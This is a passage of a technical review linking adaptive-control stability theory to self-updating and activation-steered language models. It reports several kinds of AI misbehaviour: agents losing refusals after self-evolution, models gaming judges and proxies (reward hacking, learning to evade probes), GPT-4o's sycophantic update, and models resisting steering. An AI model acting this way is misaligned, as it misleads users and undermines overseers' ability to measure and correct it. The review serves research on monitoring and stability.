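- The controller could control every plant in the set if it knew the parameters. For a plant with one past output and one past push, this means that the push always has some effect.
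- The estimator takes an undamped step, described below.

Convexity matters because moving an estimate to the nearest point of a convex set never takes it further from any point in the set, including the true one. Convexity and the third condition together also require the designer to know whether a push raises or lowers the output. A convex set that includes both possibilities also contains a plant on which the push has no effect, and the third condition rules out such a plant.

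The undamped estimator changes its estimates θ by

φe / (φ·φ),

where e is the prediction error. This is the smallest change that would have made the last prediction correct. Designers usually add a constant β to the denominator to avoid dividing by nearly zero, which gives a normalized update. Miller shows that this small precaution destroys the result.

His example is the plant y(t+1) = 2y(t) + u(t), with initial estimates of 1 and 2 for coefficients that are actually 2 and 1. The controller first sets u = −0.5y, so the output grows by half at the first step. With the undamped rule and both estimates restricted to between 1 and 2, the estimates then move to 2 and 1.4. The next two steps multiply the output by 0.57 and then 0.23. These factors are the same whether the output starts at 1 or at a millionth, because φ and e shrink in the same proportion.

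With β = 1 and an initial output of 0.01, the first update changes the estimates by less than 0.0002. The output then keeps growing by about 50% per step until it is large enough for the updates to change the estimates appreciably. Smaller starting values lead to greater total amplification, so no single c works for all of them.

Miller offers a compromise for designers who worry about dividing by a tiny number. The estimator skips an update when the error is larger than any plant in the set could produce without noise, since noise must then dominate the error. A dead zone does the reverse, skipping updates when the error is small. Miller's rule catches only extreme cases. In Tsakalis's example with a signal of 0.002 and settings between −4 and 4, the misleading error was 0.01, but the rule would skip only errors above 0.016.

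The theorem is consistent with Tsakalis's proof that arbitrarily small disturbances can cause large bursts. His bursts appear when the signal rises from near zero to full size, and Miller's bound grows with the command in the same way. When the command is zero, however, small noise can cause only proportionally small deviations.

Miller extends the result to plants that change somewhat over time and to some unmodelled dynamics, but the theorem gives no practical value for c, which could be large. Its conditions would be hard for a steering loop to meet, for much the same reasons as with the scalar proof. The operator would also need to know what range the plant's parameters fall in.

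### Counterparts in machine learning

Gaudio and colleagues match these safeguards with methods that machine-learning engineers use, which makes it easier to see which safeguards might be useful in a self-updating language model. Some of the matches are exact, but others are misleading.

Of these limits, leakage has the closest match in ordinary model training. L2 regularization, a penalty of (σ/2)θ² on the size of the weights, adds exactly the term −σθ to the update. A penalty on the squared distance from the original model's weights is leakage towards those weights, which serve as a working default. Developers who fine-tune language models often penalise the difference between the old and new models' output probabilities instead. This matches leakage less closely, because it restrains behaviour only on the prompts in the training data, and the weights can still drift in directions that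 those prompts do not test.

Gaudio and colleagues suggest early stopping as a counterpart to the dead zone. In early stopping, engineers end training when results on separate data start to get worse. The purpose is similar, but early stopping is usually a single decision, while a dead zone lets adaptation resume whenever the error grows. The error margin in the hinge loss, which is common in training classifiers, is a better match because an example causes no update once the model gets it right by that margin.

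Projection corresponds to projected gradient descent. Limiting the norm of the weights, or their distance from their original values, means projecting them onto a ball. The guarantee from control engineering does not carry over, because it relies on engineers choosing a set in which they can check every plant or gain. Nobody can check every model within a given distance of a network with billions of weights, and a small change in the weights can cause a large change in behaviour.

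Gradient clipping caps the size of each update and, like normalization, is weak against drift. A cap of 0.01 would never affect the settled scalar loop, whose updates are ten times smaller. The cap also applies only to individual steps, so a million small steps in the same direction can still add up to a large change.

The loosest match is with optimizers such as Adam, which divide each update by the typical size of recent gradients. Gaudio and colleagues compare this with normalization by the signal. The two have a similar effect on large gradients, but Adam also enlarges small ones. If a tiny gradient keeps the same sign, its average and its typical size are nearly equal, so their ratio is close to 1 and the setting moves by nearly the full step size. In the scalar example with a step size of 0.01 per time unit, the gain would reach the lag limit after about 1,500 time units, compared with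 11.7 million under the plain update with γ = 0.01. A steering loop that used Adam to tune its own gain would therefore need projection or leakage far more than one that used the plain rule.

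## What happens to models that update on their own outputs

The most direct evidence on self-adjusting loops in neural networks comes from models that change their own weights during use. Such a model usually has no correct answers to learn from, so it learns from its own predictions. Niu and colleagues list the signals it can use for this, such as its confidence or the agreement between its answers.

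### Image classifiers that adapt without labels

An image classifier trained on clear photographs becomes less accurate in fog or at night. Test-time adaptation updates the model on each new batch of images to recover the lost accuracy. One widely used method, Tent, reduces the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the model's predictions.

With two classes, let z be the difference between their scores and p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) the probability of the first class. The slope of the entropy with respect to z is −zp(1 − p), so an update that lowers the entropy follows

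dz/dt = zp(1 − p).

z is positive when the first class leads and negative when the second class leads. The update moves z further from zero in both cases, so the leading class gains whether or not it is correct.

Because all images pass through the same weights, an error on one image affects the others. If fog makes many images look slightly more like one class, each update strengthens the model's preference for that class, and the model predicts it more often in the next batch. In the worst case, the model ends up predicting only a few classes for all images.

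Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, found that earlier benchmarks ended too soon to show this. They built a benchmark with runs of 7.5 million images, ten times the usual length, in which one kind of image corruption gradually replaces another. They count a model as collapsed when it becomes less accurate than the same model without adaptation, even if it still gives more than a few different answers. By that definition, all but one of the leading methods they tested eventually collapsed. The table gives the accuracy of some of these methods in percent.

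| Method | Shorter benchmark | Long, easy | Long, medium | Long, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA lowers the entropy only of predictions that are already fairly confident and differ from earlier ones. EATA adds a penalty on the distance between the current and original weights, which acts as leakage by pulling the weights back towards a working default. ETA did slightly better than EATA on the shorter benchmark but failed on the longer one. Similarly, the unprotected scalar loop had the smallest error shortly before it became unstable.

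The penalty does not always prevent collapse. With a different network, a vision transformer, EATA's accuracy at the medium level was 38.5%, compared with 42.0% without adaptation.

### Resetting the weights

Press and colleagues propose a simple remedy, RDumb, which uses ETA's update but restores the original weights every 1,000 steps. This limits how long errors can build up, and RDumb did better than every other method in their main comparison. However, each reset also discards any useful adaptation, and a fixed interval may be too long for some image streams and too short for others.

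Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reset the model only when its predictions become concentrated on too few classes. Their method, Adaptive and Selective Reset, averages the class scores over a batch, converts the averages to probabilities p(c) and computes

C = Σ p(c) ln p(c),

where the sum runs over all classes c. With 1,000 classes, C is −6.9 when the predictions are spread evenly, −2.3 when ten classes share them equally and 0 when one class takes them all. The software also keeps a running average of C, and it triggers a reset when

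current C > running average of earlier values.

The average starts deliberately high, which prevents early resets, and then falls towards the current readings. Once it is close to them, ordinary fluctuations can trigger a reset even in a healthy model, so the rule works partly as a timer. Unnecessary resets seem to do little harm. When Lim and colleagues lowered the threshold in a controlled test to cause more of them, accuracy improved.

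The size of the excess determines what share of the layers to reset. The reset starts from the output, because corruption from wrong labels tends to begin there. If the share is 0.5, for example, a 15-layer network loses the adaptation in its last 8 layers.

On the hardest level of the long benchmark, accuracy fell as concentration rose, with a correlation of -0.88. Adaptive and Selective Reset raised accuracy at that level from 15.41% with fixed resets to 22.21%, a gain of 6.8 percentage points, or 44.12% in relative terms. At the easy level, the gain was less than 2 percentage points.

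Resetting only some layers was at least as important as the timing of the resets. In one run at the hardest level, accuracy was 21.4% with the complete method, 17.2% with resets at a fixed interval, and 16.0% with resets of the whole network.

The trigger is useful because it measures how concentrated predictions are across a batch, which the entropy of single predictions does not show. A model can become more certain about each image either by recognising it correctly or by giving every image the same label. Concentration across the batch distinguishes these cases as long as the images are varied.

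### Small steering modules that update themselves

Of these image methods, *SPeaR* (Dip and Etemad, 2026) is the closest to activation steering. It leaves the trained classifier unchanged and inserts small modules between its stages. Each module multiplies every channel of the activation by a number γ and adds a number β. Only these numbers change during use, and there are between 64 and about 4,600 of them, depending on the network.

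Dip and Etemad's update combines three terms. An entropy term reduces uncertainty but, like a dead zone, switches off when average uncertainty is below a threshold. An anchor term pulls γ towards 1 and β towards 0, a form of leakage towards no steering. A diversity term penalises predictions that favour some classes over others across a batch.

They then removed the terms one at a time from a simplified version of the method. The table shows the error rate, in percent, on two sets of corrupted photographs, one with 10 classes and one with 100.

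| Version | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.1 | 46.5 |
| All three terms | 24.0 | 40.8 |
| Without the anchor | 24.8 | 41.5 |
| Without the diversity term | 58.7 | 68.0 |

Without the diversity term, adaptation did more harm than good, even with the two safeguards borrowed from control engineering, the threshold and the anchor, still in place.

The diversity term assumes the classes arrive in roughly equal numbers. If nearly every image in a stream showed a dog, the term would push some predictions away from the right answer. A language model has no short list of classes that should appear equally often, so its designers would need another measure of variety.

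When Dip and Etemad applied 15 corruptions in sequence without resetting the model, SPeaR's accuracy on clean images stayed within about 2 points of the original. ETA's results show that a method can pass a similar test and still fail in a longer one. Leaving the original weights unchanged does not guarantee stability either. In the same experiment on ImageNet photographs, Buffer Layers, which also trains inserted modules, had an error rate above 99% from the second corruption onwards.

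Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid gradient updates in *Not Every Correction Helps*. Their method uses statistics on earlier images to propose a correction to the frozen model's prediction. It then estimates whether the correction would improve the prediction and applies all, part or none of it. The corrected predictions still feed back into the statistics, but poorly supported corrections have less influence on later ones.

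### Language models that learn from a majority vote

A language model can learn from its own answers by answering each question several times. The software treats the most common final answer as correct and updates the weights to make matching answers more likely. This often works well. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) reports an average gain of 20.4 percentage points across 42 combinations of models and tests.

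Updating a model on a vote among its own answers can help even when the vote picks the wrong answer. Wrong answers are usually scattered, so most of them disagree with the vote, and the update makes them less likely. The danger is a systematic mistake that many of the answers share, because the update then reinforces the mistake and makes the correct answer less likely.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 17,398 competition problems, rewarding answers that matched the majority of its own answers. Its accuracy on other tests at first rose about as fast as in training with correct answers. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the reward for agreement jumped. By the end, the model was writing essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem,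 which earns the maximum reward because identical answers always match the majority.

Accuracy stayed high when the same method was applied to a fixed set of 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model still settled on a single response to nearly every problem, but the responses differed between problems. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that accuracy stayed high because the set was small. Once all the answers to a problem are the same, they earn the same reward and the model has nothing left to learn from that problem. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the answers still differ.

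Researchers use "collapse" for two different outcomes. A model may settle on one answer for each question, which removes variety but can leave accuracy intact, or it may give the same answer to every question, which destroys accuracy.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that performance rose and then fell with every reward they tested that came only from the model's own outputs. They show that such rewards sharpen the preferences the model started with. Models trained on small datasets avoided collapse even when all their initial majority answers were wrong.

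### Why more problems can cause collapse

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, set out to explain another of their results, that training was stable with 128 or fewer problems but consistently went wrong with 512 or more. In Ding's simplest model, each problem has two possible answers, A and B, and a score

z = u + λv.

The number u belongs to one problem, while v is shared by all of them and might represent a general preference for answer A. The coupling λ is the strength of the shared part. If p is the probability of answer A and three samples vote, the average update to z is proportional to

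F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

As with entropy, the leading answer gains probability. If half the problems lean towards A and half towards B, their pulls on v cancel. If chance then shifts v slightly towards A, and the probabilities lie between about 0.21 and 0.79, the problems that favour A pull harder and the others pull less, so v moves further towards A.

The model is also settling on a separate answer to each problem, and once the probabilities leave that range, a small shared shift dies out. With N problems, each receives 1/N of the training, so the model settles on each answer N times more slowly. Every problem updates the shared number v, so v grows at a rate that does not depend on N. A larger set of problems therefore gives the shared preference more time to take over.

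In Ding's simulations, collapse began when

λ²N ln(F*/F₀) was greater than about 2.6,

where F₀ is the initial size of F and F* is its largest possible value, 0.096. If every problem starts with a 62% preference for one answer, F₀ is 0.058 and the logarithm is 0.51. With a coupling of 0.1, the threshold is then about 500 problems, and with a coupling of 0.2 it is about 130. These couplings are illustrations, not measurements on a language model.

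Ding also tested the mechanism in a small transformer. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it caused collapse again, which supports the explanation. But predictions based on the network's initial state underestimated the risk, partly because the couplings changed during training, so the formula is not a reliable safety limit for a real model.

### Three regimes for one question

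Even with a single question, the reward for agreement can remove all variety unless something opposes it. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how strong the opposition has to be. Suppose a question has n possible answers with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The reward for an answer is the chance that another sample agrees with it, and a smoothing term of strength c pulls all the probabilities towards 1/n. The score of answer i then changes as

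dzᵢ/dt = pᵢ(pᵢ − S) + c(1/n − pᵢ),

where S is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is also the average reward.

When the answers are almost equally likely, each probability is 1/n plus a small deviation εᵢ. To first order, S is 1/n, and the equation reduces to

dzᵢ/dt = (1/n − c)εᵢ.

Small deviations grow if c is below 1/n and die out if it is above. For ten answers, the boundary is 0.1.

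To find the other boundary, suppose that one answer has probability M and the others share the rest equally. The leader's score changes as

dz/dt = (nM − 1) × [M(1 − M)/(n − 1) − c/n].

Since M is greater than 1/n, the leader gains when c is less than nM(1 − M)/(n − 1) and loses when c is greater. M(1 − M) is at most 1/4, so any leader loses when c is above n/(4(n − 1)), which is 0.278 for ten answers.

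| Smoothing c, ten answers | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | One answer takes over and settles at 95% |
| 0.2, leader starts at 20% | All answers return to 10% |
| 0.2, leader starts at 30% | The leader grows to 76% |
| 0.3 | All answers return to 10% |

A policy is the model's distribution over answers. With smoothing below 0.1, only collapsed policies are stable, and above 0.278, only the evenly spread policy is. Between these values both are stable, and the starting point decides which one the model reaches. Preventing collapse therefore takes less smoothing than reversing it, since a nearly even policy stays that way just above 0.1 but a collapsed one recovers only above 0.278.

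Hwang and Hwang tested the upper boundary on a language model of 1.5 billion parameters that answered ten-option questions with a single letter. The theory, corrected for samples of 16 answers, predicted recovery at a smoothing of 0.243. When they slowly increased the smoothing, all four runs recovered at that value or within one measurement of it. The boundaries depend on the reward, and for a majority vote under similar conditions they are 0.363 and 0.766.

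Hwang and Hwang prove that any term that treats all answers alike, such as smoothing, preserves the order of their probabilities. Smoothing can therefore keep the right answer available, but it cannot make that answer more probable than a wrong majority answer.

### The same bonus before and after normalization

Instead of smoothing, designers can add a bonus for rare answers. Its effect depends on where they add it in GRPO, a common training algorithm that divides the rewards in each group of answers by their standard deviation.

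Suppose that seven of eight answers agree and one differs. The majority answers earn a reward of 1 and the odd one earns 0. An answer's bonus is −c ln(share), where its share is the fraction of the group that gave it. The odd answer's bonus is therefore larger than the others' by

c ln 8 − c ln(8/7) = c ln 7 = 1.95c.

If the software adds the bonus before the division, the odd answer scores higher when 1.95c is greater than 1, so c must exceed 0.514. The division scales both sides equally, so it does not change the result.

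The standard deviation of seven ones and a zero is 0.33, so dividing by it turns the reward gap of 1 into 3.02. The division does not enlarge a bonus added afterwards, so the odd answer now gains only when 1.95c is greater than 3.02, which requires c to exceed 1.554. As the answers approach agreement, the standard deviation shrinks and the division magnifies the remaining reward gap more, just when the bonus is needed to counter it.

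| Answers per group | Bonus added before | Added after, answers still varied | Added after, near collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.514 | 1.375 | 1.554 |
| 16 | 0.369 | 0.938 | 1.526 |
| 32 | 0.291 | 0.705 | 1.674 |
| 64 | 0.241 | 0.565 | 1.946 |

The third column is for questions without a fixed list of answers. While the answers are still varied, adding the bonus after the division makes the required coefficient two to three times as large. For groups of 64 near collapse, it makes the coefficient eight times as large.

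Hwang and Hwang checked this on 128 problems from the MATH-500 test, chosen so that the model's leading answer was initially wrong on half of them. They counted a problem as collapsed when one answer made up at least 95% of the samples, and excluded problems that started close to that level. After 200 steps without a bonus, between 66% and 79% of the problems had collapsed. Adding a bonus of 0.6 before the division reduced the share to at most 1.9% in all six runs. Adding the same bonus after the division left the share at 62% to 77%.

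Preventing collapse had a drawback. The next table gives the share of problems solved by a single answer (pass@1), the share with at least one correct answer among 32 (pass@32), and the accuracy when a separate model picked the best of 32.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@32 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4% | not given here | 60.3% |
| Majority vote | 48.1% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
| Majority vote with bonus | 36.5% | 71.0% | 56.9% |

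With the bonus, the model kept more correct answers among its samples but lost nearly all of the improvement in single answers. Choosing among the samples recovered some of the benefit, but the untrained model did best on that measure. The bonus therefore suits a system that can choose well among answers better than one that gives the user its first answer.

### How self-reinforcement differs from drift

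In classical parameter drift, the target comes from outside, and a persistent disturbance pushes the gain upwards.

A majority vote has no fixed target because the answer it rewards changes with the model. When answers are spread almost evenly and there is no smoothing, the equation above becomes dzᵢ/dt = εᵢ/n, so any preference grows even without a continuing disturbance. The usual warning signs also differ from those of a drifting controller, whose measured error stays small until the loop becomes unstable. In a self-reinforcing model, the reward can rise while accuracy is already falling.

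Shafayat and colleagues also trained a model on fixed labels, using the majority answers from the original model. Training remained stable and reached about the same performance as the version with changing labels. Many of the fixed labels were presumably wrong, but the model's later answers could no longer change them.

He and colleagues also tested a reward based on self-verification, on tasks where checking a solution is easier than finding one. This reward produced sustained improvement without the collapse they saw with rewards for confidence or agreement, so the source of the reward seems to matter more than whether the model updates itself.

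We can infer that a steering loop with a fixed setpoint and a fixed probe would not have this fault, although its gain could still drift. A loop that used the model's recent average politeness as its setpoint would have no fixed reference, and one that used the model's grades of its own politeness could reward the model's existing biases. Xuan and colleagues' assistant takes feedback from users, so its target is at least partly outside the model.

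### Changes in safety behaviour

Majority-vote training can also strengthen behaviour that nobody meant to train. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, studied five small language models that updated themselves on mathematics problems. Training on mathematics alone mostly left their responses to harmful requests unchanged. When the researchers mixed harmful requests into the training data, the updates tended to strengthen whichever response was already more common. Models that mostly refused usually began to refuse more often, while one that mostly complied with a certain set of requests began to comply with them more often.

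In both cases, the models improved less at mathematics than they did without the harmful requests. Adding ordinary instructions instead also made the tested models more likely to comply with harmful requests, possibly because the vote rewarded following instructions in general. Filtering out only harmful requests would therefore not solve the whole problem.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured safety in models that train on tasks they generate themselves. In two such models, tested every 10 steps over 200 steps of training, the share of safe responses declined gradually. A separate agent that learned to operate a computer lost its tendency to refuse harmful instructions and stopped avoiding phishing websites.

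Agents can change in this way without updates to their weights. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through a set of software tasks three times and summarise what it learned. With these summaries in its context, the agent's refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. This comparison does not separate the effect of the summaries' content from the effect of a longer prompt.

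In another experiment, the same researchers gave seven leading models records of past actions and the feedback on them, across 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, several models chose actions that had earned good feedback before but worked against the user or the business. A customer service agent, for example, might offer refunds nobody had asked for because refunds had earned high ratings. The researchers wrote the records by hand, so the result shows how models respond to misleading records, not how often an agent would collect them in real use.

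These studies changed weights or memories. The evidence is less direct for language models whose steering vectors change during use. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes a method that optimises steering vectors at run time to increase a reward, while penalising shifts in the output probabilities away from the original model's. The reward can come from an outside evaluator, which would avoid the self-reinforcement of a majority vote.

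A steering vector can weaken safety even if it is never updated. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that vectors for seemingly harmless behaviours made a 7-billion-parameter model more vulnerable to every type of jailbreak (an attempt to get around a model's refusals) tested. Removing the best-known refusal direction from the vectors did not reliably restore safety, because several independent directions contribute to refusal. A self-adjusting loop that measured only the intended trait would not detect such a change.

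## Faulty measurements and models that resist steering

The stability proof for the scalar example assumes an accurate measurement and a plant that responds to the control input in a fixed way. Engineers can often come close to meeting both conditions. A thermometer may read half a degree too high, but turning up the radiator does not normally increase its error, and the room does not resist the heating. Neither assumption is safe for a steered language model, and the comparison with adaptive control is weakest here.

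### The reading and the behaviour

Steering loops respond to a reading of the behaviour rather than to the behaviour itself. In CLABS, the probe that takes this reading is the steering vector, with its sign reversed when the goal is to suppress a behaviour. The stability proof by Eshraghi and colleagues covers the error in this reading, but not the toxicity or emotion of the text, which they assessed separately.

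CLABS has some protection because it steers at one layer and reads each token's activation there before steering it. Earlier steering can therefore affect the reading only through the words the model has written since. A clamp lacks this protection because the reading equals the target as soon as the clamp acts, whatever happens to the text.

A second measurement of a different kind can help show whether a reading is trustworthy. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied how coding assistants depart from their usual manner over long sessions. A judge model scored the replies, and software separately counted simple features such as hedging phrases and line breaks. Both showed the same broad shift, which suggests that the judge's quirks did not produce it. A steering loop that relies on a single probe has no second measurement to compare with its readings.

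### When the score rises and quality falls

A probe or a judge is a proxy, a measurement used in place of what the designer wants. Over-optimization occurs when the proxy keeps improving while the real result gets worse. Suppose a push of m raises the reading by m and produces text of quality m − 0.1m². A setpoint of 5 gives the highest quality, 2.5, while a setpoint of 10 gives a quality of zero. The controller can reach both setpoints exactly, so the error signal is zero in both cases.

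In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this pattern in training. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions. GPT-4o mini judged each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Every 20 steps, the team graded answers to a separate set of questions with both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much.

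Both scores rose at first. The training judge's score kept rising to 72%, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600. In a second experiment, on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46%. Over the last 200 steps of that run, the reward on the training questions averaged 94.8%, so an operator watching only the reward would have seen no problem.

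The stronger judge also makes mistakes. A fixed bias would shift its whole curve up or down, so it could not make the curve fall while the other rose, but a bias that changed with the model's style could. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also examined which criteria the training judge credited too easily and how the answers changed. Both analyses pointed to template-like shortcuts in the answers.

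The proposed remedy is to leave out a random part of the criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut earns a reward every time. With about half the criteria left out, performance on science questions still fell by 16.4 points, compared with 21.5 when all were used.

Code-writing agents show a similar trend. An earlier study included in *SpecBench* (2026) measured how often agents improved their score without improving on the real task. The rate rose from 26.4% after 10 optimization steps to 57.8% after 100.

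The proxy can also mislead when only a prompt changes. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a production system in which automatically revising the prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects, which was its job.

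Adding a second judge may not solve the problem. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studies models that improve against a judge that has no reference answers. The resulting errors persuade through their content as well as their style, and they transfer across model families. A model trained against a probe may also learn to evade it, so the probe's reading improves while the behaviour continues.

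None of these experiments adjusted a steering strength. A controller with one gain has far fewer ways to exploit a judge than a training run that changes billions of weights. But Wahi shows that the danger doesn't depend only on how far a system moves from its starting behaviour. A small change is enough to exploit the judge's mistake if that mistake lies close to what the model already does.

### Is a sensor error just another disturbance?

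Control theory already allows for sensors with bounded errors. If the error is fixed, the trait settles off target by the size of the bias, as the earlier calculation for a biased probe showed. Wahi makes the same point about scores, since a judge that adds the same amount to every answer's score still ranks the answers correctly. If the probe is never wrong by more than 0.3 at any strength the controller can use, holding the reading at its setpoint keeps the trait within 0.3 of the setpoint. The gain may still drift, but the usual safeguards against drift apply.

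The reply fails when the error grows with the push. To see why, take the scalar example without a disturbance, and let the push shift the reading directly as well as changing the trait:

dx/dt = x + u

y = x + ηu

u = −ky, dk/dt = y².

Here x is the trait's real deviation, y is the reading, and η is the amount by which one unit of push shifts the reading without any change in the trait. Solving for the push gives

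u = −kx / (1 + ηk).

The push per unit of real deviation stays below 1/η at any gain, and this plant needs more than 1. With η = 0.5, the controller still works, but only with a gain above 2 instead of above 1. With η = 1, no gain is high enough.

If that loop starts with a deviation of 1 and a gain of 0, the exact solution is

x = 1 + t, k = t, y = 1.

After 100 time units, the real deviation is 101 and the reading is still 1. The operator would see a small, constant error and a rising gain while the trait moved steadily further from its setpoint.

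This is a calculation, not a measurement on a language model. It does show that before relying on the engineer's reply, an operator would have to compare the probe reading with an independent assessment of the text at every steering strength the controller may use. Checking that the probe is accurate on unsteered text is not enough.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A much slower feedback loop at OpenAI failed in a similar way. The system being controlled was GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the measurements included user ratings. OpenAI closed the loop by training and releasing updated versions of the model, about five in its first year.

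OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made one of its models sycophantic. The model flattered users and, more seriously, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The ratings probably made the model more sycophantic because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

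The checks before release did not stop the update. The new model generally did well on tests with fixed sets of prompts, but none of the tests used for release decisions measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and liked it. That trial was a poor check on the ratings because it also relied largely on users' approval and so had the same bias. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive numbers and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

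The release began on 24 April and reached all users the next day. After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which had made replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

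People made the decisions in this loop, and the account covers a single update. OpenAI published no figures for sycophancy over time and did not isolate the effect of each change. The case is good evidence that a biased measurement can pass several layers of review, but it does not show a loop running away over repeated updates. The quick recovery depended on a stored earlier version, much as the image classifiers recovered when software restored their original weights.

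### A model that checks its own answers

The measurement is least independent when one model both writes an answer and judges it. *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng, 2026) describes this as a loop in which the same model is both controller and plant. The model answers a question, then reviews and revises its answer, sometimes over several rounds. Each round corrects some wrong answers and makes some right ones wrong.

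Let a be the accuracy before a round, c the share of wrong answers that the round corrects and s the share of right answers that it spoils. The accuracy then changes by

(1 − a)c − as,

so a round helps only if

c/s > a/(1 − a).

At 90% accuracy, the right-hand side is 9. There are nine right answers for every wrong one, so the correction rate must be more than nine times the spoiling rate. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, independently derives the same condition and gives thresholds of 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a model that spoils more than 1 in 19 right answers loses accuracy even if it corrects every wrong one.

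If the correction rate c and the spoiling rate s stay the same from round to round, the accuracy moves towards c/(c + s), wherever it started. With a correction rate of 10% and a spoiling rate of 2%, it approaches 83.3%, and each round closes 12% of the remaining gap. A model that starts at 70% therefore improves, and one that starts at 90% gets worse. In the sense used for steering loops, this process is stable on both sides of what Liu and Meng call a stability threshold, because the accuracy settles smoothly in either case. The threshold determines whether it settles above or below its starting value.

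Liu and Meng tested seven models on school mathematics, harder mathematics problems and multi-step reasoning questions. Self-correction raised o3-mini's accuracy by 3.4 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 0.6, and left o4-mini's unchanged. The other four models, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. The three models that did not lose accuracy changed fewer than 0.5% of their right answers to wrong ones.

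A change of prompt supports this explanation. GPT-4o-mini changed 2% of its right answers to wrong ones and lost 6.2 points. When prompted to verify its answer first, it changed none and gained 0.2 points. The same prompt made little difference to models that already kept almost all their right answers. Preventing new errors therefore stopped the loss, but for a real improvement the model must also correct more of its mistakes, which Liu and Meng think probably depends on training.

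Both rates depend on the arrangement in which a model is used. Reitich had one model solve 500 arithmetic problems again after seeing another model's worked solutions. With solutions from Mistral, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 wrong answers and changed 10 right ones to wrong, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

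Reitich also reanalyses a published experiment that shows the value of accurate measurement. GPT-4 first answered 191 of 200 school maths problems correctly. After it reviewed its own answers, only 183 were correct, so it must have spoiled at least eight. When the researchers instead told the model which answers were already right, and it revised only the others, it got 195 correct. The model could fix some of its mistakes, but it could not reliably tell which answers needed fixing.

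### Models that recover from steering

Even with a perfect probe, the model may counteract the steering. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that a model can drift off topic under steering, interrupt itself with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right", and return to the question while the steering continues. They call this endogenous steering resistance.

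They gave models 38 requests to explain something, such as how to calculate a probability, and steered each reply towards an unrelated topic. The steering directions were features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many, often interpretable, parts. They set each feature's strength so that the model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 on average. A judge model split each reply into attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started again, and scored each attempt.

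In one example, Llama 3.3 70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, because it was being steered with a feature for body positions. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. The score rose from 0 for the first attempt to 75 for the second, which still contained a stray reference to optics.

McKenzie and colleagues collected more than 4,500 steered replies from each of five models. Llama 3.3 70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of replies, and in 3.8% of replies its last attempt was better than its first. The other four models, Llama 3.1 8B and the 2B, 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2, improved on their first attempt in fewer than 1% of replies. Without steering, no model restarted its answer in 7,892 trials. The largest model also differed from the others in design and training, so the comparison does not establish that size causes the resistance.

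The researchers looked for an internal cause and found 26 features whose activity differed between replies that matched their question and replies that did not. Setting these features to zero reduced the share of replies with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5% and the share of successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing 26 random features with similar activity did not reduce recovery. However, about half of the 26 features were equally active or less active when the text was off topic, so they do not form a simple off-topic detector.

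Much of this restarting does not require the model to detect steering internally, because reading the off-topic text is enough to trigger it. When the researchers gave an unsteered model the off-topic opening of a steered reply, it started again in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. A comparable steered model started again in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts succeeded. Continued steering therefore makes recovery harder.

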